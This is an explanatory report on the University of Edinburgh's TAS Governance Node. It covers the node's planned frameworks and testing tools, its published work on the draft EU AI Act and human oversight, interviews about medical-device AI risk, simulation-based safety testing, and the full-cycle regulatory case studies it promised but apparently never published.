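The Edinburgh node, which called itself the TAS Governance Node on its website, wanted governance to be "co-designed with the systems themselves". Developers often build a system first and then ask a regulator to approve it, but a regulator who sees only the finished product can miss the most important decisions. The node's researchers planned to study the whole life of a system, because developers revise AI repeatedly and many organisations contribute to it.

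One of the three products the node promised was a set of frameworks to connect legal and ethical principles with fast-changing design. A development team that retrains its model every week, for instance, needs to know what a principle such as privacy requires it to check each time.

The node also promised tools to help developers, regulators and independent third parties test whether a system works, find out how it fails and manage the evidence. The remaining product was a set of "full-cycle case studies" that would follow autonomous systems through regulation from start to finish, as the node's partners experienced it.

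The case studies were meant to inform debate about "reflexive regulation", which generally means that regulators learn from how their rules work in practice and adjust them. A rule for drones, for example, would come with a way to check whether it still suits newer models.

The University of Edinburgh describes the two phases on the node's research page. In the first, the researchers would develop the framework and tools on their own test systems. In the second, which would last 18 months, they would work with partners and regulators on deploying or certifying the full-cycle case studies. The node's most ambitious product therefore depended on the shorter phase and on organisations it did not control.

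The node planned to draw its case studies from mobility (including drones), medical screening and diagnosis, and social care. According to Horizon, the effects it hoped to have included a shorter certification process for developers, guidance and a detailed modelling framework for regulators, and better public understanding of autonomous systems.

### An illustration: a hospital drone

An invented example shows how the node's four pillars could fit together. Suppose a company wants to fly blood samples between two hospitals by drone, beyond the pilot's line of sight. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Delivering Scalable UAS BVLOS in the Specific Category* states the regulator's ambition to make such flights routine across the UK. The authority's *Regulator sets out vision for scaling drone operations across UK airspace* lists some of what these flights will need, including electronic detection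 of other aircraft, systems to avoid conflicts in flight, and reliable links with remote pilots. The company would therefore want evidence of what happens if the link fails as a helicopter approaches.

The legal and social researchers would work out who counts as the pilot once the link is lost, and what duties the company and the manufacturer each owe to other people. Their colleagues would use computational tools to simulate thousands of encounters and estimate how often, and in what conditions, the drone fails to avoid the helicopter.

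The ethnographers would watch remote pilots at work. They might find that pilots ignore an alarm because it goes off too often, which a simulation of the drone alone would not show. If a trial flight had a near miss, researchers would use causal modelling to assess whether it would still have happened with a working link or an earlier alarm.

The company could combine all this into one safety argument for the regulator. It would also make sense to start early, because a useless alarm is much cheaper to replace before the design is settled.

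### The law's answer: keep a person in charge

The node's clearest published work on linking law with design is *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022), a close reading of the EU's AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021. HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The paper does not draw on research data.

The draft placed its main duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or law enforcement. They had to examine their data for bias, automatically record the system's operation and test for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They also had to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

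Many computer scientists had read the EU's earlier data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and had developed techniques to provide one. The draft AI Act, however, treated explanation only as a means of helping people prevent harm. "Action not explanation is imperative," Urquhart and two colleagues wrote. On this view, a nurse who knows why a pump is giving the wrong dose but cannot stop it does not have oversight. The researchers wanted developers to study the places where people would use a system and design the controls with those people.

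The draft addressed the problem the node had diagnosed, the weakening position of the person in charge, by requiring developers to design systems with a role for that person. That can help when there is time to act, but not when a vehicle has to brake before anyone could react.

Urquhart and colleagues worried instead that a company could meet every design requirement and still build a system that violates fundamental rights. They also pointed out that the draft gave citizens no rights of their own, although other laws might protect them.

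### What practitioners said about risk

In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) turned from the text of the law to the people who work with it, to learn how they recognise and deal with risk in their jobs. The term "epistopics" comes from the sociology of science and refers to topics of knowledge, such as measurement or proof, that people handle differently in different workplaces.

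They held five online conversations of about an hour each, without set questions. Three of the five participants worked for a medical-device company. The others were a cyber-security expert at an electronics company and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical-device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

The cyber-security expert described a car braking system with around 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning. Safety engineers who had to sign off the brakes had said in interviews that there was no machine learning on the vehicle. This case is more worrying than the autopilot because the engineers, unlike a pilot, did not know about the automation they were taking responsibility for.

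The medical-device company's research director described software that classified about 90% of images itself and passed the rest to a person. Some customers disliked having to check one image in ten, but more automation would have meant more mistakes, at a rate the director put at about one in 100. The product's safety therefore depended partly on what customers would put up with. It also depended on where in the workflow they used it, because the accuracy differed when the English disease-screening service put the automation at two different points. A regulator who tested only the software would miss both effects.

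Crabtree and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no general framework for managing AI risk covers any of the risks they found. This seems too strong, because by their own account in 2022, the draft AI Act required developers to document a system's limits and its interaction with other hardware and software, and to consider its users and their surroundings. They made the narrower point more convincingly that the Act did not show developers how to consider users and surroundings.

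*Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) focused on medical devices and reported four one-hour interviews with a regulator's software specialist and three members of a device company's development team. Some quotations match those in the risk paper almost word for word, so both papers evidently draw on the same conversations and are not independent confirmation of each other.

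The specialist, who had worked with the classification rules, explained that regulators classify devices by risk, often by comparing them with earlier products. A new kind of AI may have no earlier product to compare it with. The rules also contain little about automation beyond whether a device informs or drives treatment. This account supports the node's diagnosis fairly directly.

Software that keeps learning is even harder to regulate, because approval is slow and the product may change again before approval is granted. The device company dealt with this by freezing its model before sale. The MHRA had proposed that manufacturers set out planned changes in advance, but Crabtree and colleagues warned that many small changes could add up to a substantially different device.

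McGarry and colleagues also questioned whether accuracy alone can show that a medical system is trustworthy. If a disease progresses slowly, a doctor may catch a missed case at the patient's next visit. A false alarm can cost the health service more than a missed case, because it leads to unnecessary tests or treatment for a healthy patient.

Five people are too few to show how common these problems are, and the medical evidence comes from one company and one regulator. Crabtree and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that a qualitative study should be judged by its insight rather than its numbers. That argument is fair when the aim is to discover that a risk exists. A more serious limitation is that the device company had to approve reports of the conversations before publication. Many other partners of the node refused to discuss their AI risks on the record.

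### Tools for finding failures

The technical researchers made more visible progress on the promised tools. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to find out how a system's controls could lead to an accident. The method is systematic but informal, so a false assumption about the outside world can go unnoticed. The researchers added formal logic to check the reasoning and a driving simulator to check the assumptions.

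Their example was a car that should lock its doors when it is moving and unlock them when it is not. The controller cannot observe movement directly and relies on pulses from sensors on the wheels. With ⇔ meaning "if and only if", the design rests on this chain:

car moving ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ pulses received ⇔ lock signal sent ⇔ doors locked

If every link holds, the doors are locked exactly when the car is moving. The researchers then asked what would happen if a link broke. A faulty sensor or lock is an ordinary component failure. A more interesting case is a car that moves while its wheels are not turning. We can deduce that its doors would be unlocked, but we cannot tell by logic alone whether this could happen on a road. It happened in the simulator when the road's friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.5 or less and the car skidded.

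All the components work correctly in that case, so testing them one at a time would not expose the danger. But the researchers had to translate the logic into simulator settings by hand, and skidding is a failure that most engineers would think of anyway. They called the work a proof of concept and planned to try more realistic cases.

Another problem for testers is that they can afford only a limited number of tests. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, developed a way to choose them when nobody can inspect how a robot's controller works. Each simulated test produces a score, which is positive if the robot meets its specification and negative if it fails. A statistical model uses the scores so far to predict the result in untested situations. The next test is the one with the highest value of:

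α × estimated squared error + (1 − α) × variance

The error term favours situations similar to ones the model has predicted badly, and the variance term favours situations where the model is most uncertain. The weight α, between 0 and 1, shifts the balance between the two terms as results come in.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tried this on a simulated robot arm that reached for, moved and slid objects. Their method generally mapped the arm's performance more accurately than random or evenly spread tests, though in the reaching task it did little better than evenly spread tests when there were very few of them. After a modest number of tests, it had found a small area near the arm's base that the arm could not reach. A regulator could use a map like this to see where a robot fails and where it comes close to failing.

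Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied related ideas to an automatic braking system with a camera. A good system fails so rarely that measuring the risk by ordinary simulation would take far too many runs. They instead concentrated on the camera errors most likely to cause a failure and corrected for this when calculating the probability of failure. This gave accurate estimates from a manageable number of simulations. A certifier would find such an estimate useful, provided that the simulated errors resembled those of the real camera.

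### The missing case studies

The TAS Governance Node's *Publications* list has more than 100 entries, but it is a poor measure of what the grant produced because some entries appear twice, others are talks, and one is a 273-page Google DeepMind report with dozens of authors, including Vallor. The list does include work from every pillar. Chockler and colleagues, for example, published work on using causal models to define and measure harm. The node also lists six responses to government and parliamentary consultations, on subjects from intellectual property to AI in weapons. These are evidence that its researchers took part in policy debates, but not that anyone acted on their advice.

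The promised case studies are harder to find. No title from 2022 to 2024, the years that include the second phase, mentions a completed regulatory case study, or any case study of drones or social care. Medicine has the best coverage, with papers on the regulation of AI medical devices in the UK, the use of AI in radiology, and optometrists' views of AI. The work on vehicles is mostly about cars. The closest item on social care is a talk on robotics in health and care, which appears in the University of Edinburgh's list of node seminars. No title from those years mentions the "trustworthy by design toolkit" that Edinburgh Law School had described.

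No known published account describes a system that the node took through regulation from start to finish. Such a case study may have taken place without being published, since companies treat much of what they tell regulators as confidential, and the node's partners were reluctant to talk publicly even about risk. Although a private case study could have helped the partner involved, it could not have informed public debate about reflexive regulation.

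The timetable may also have been unrealistic. The node's second phase lasted a year and a half, and the medical-device company's research director told Crabtree and colleagues that a substantial change to an existing device could take up to that long to get through a clinical trial and a new application.

There is little evidence of later use of the node's work. The white paper that Responsible AI UK helped to write in 2025 draws on lessons from the TAS programme and has governance and regulation as one of its four themes, but this does not show that it used the Edinburgh node's own findings.
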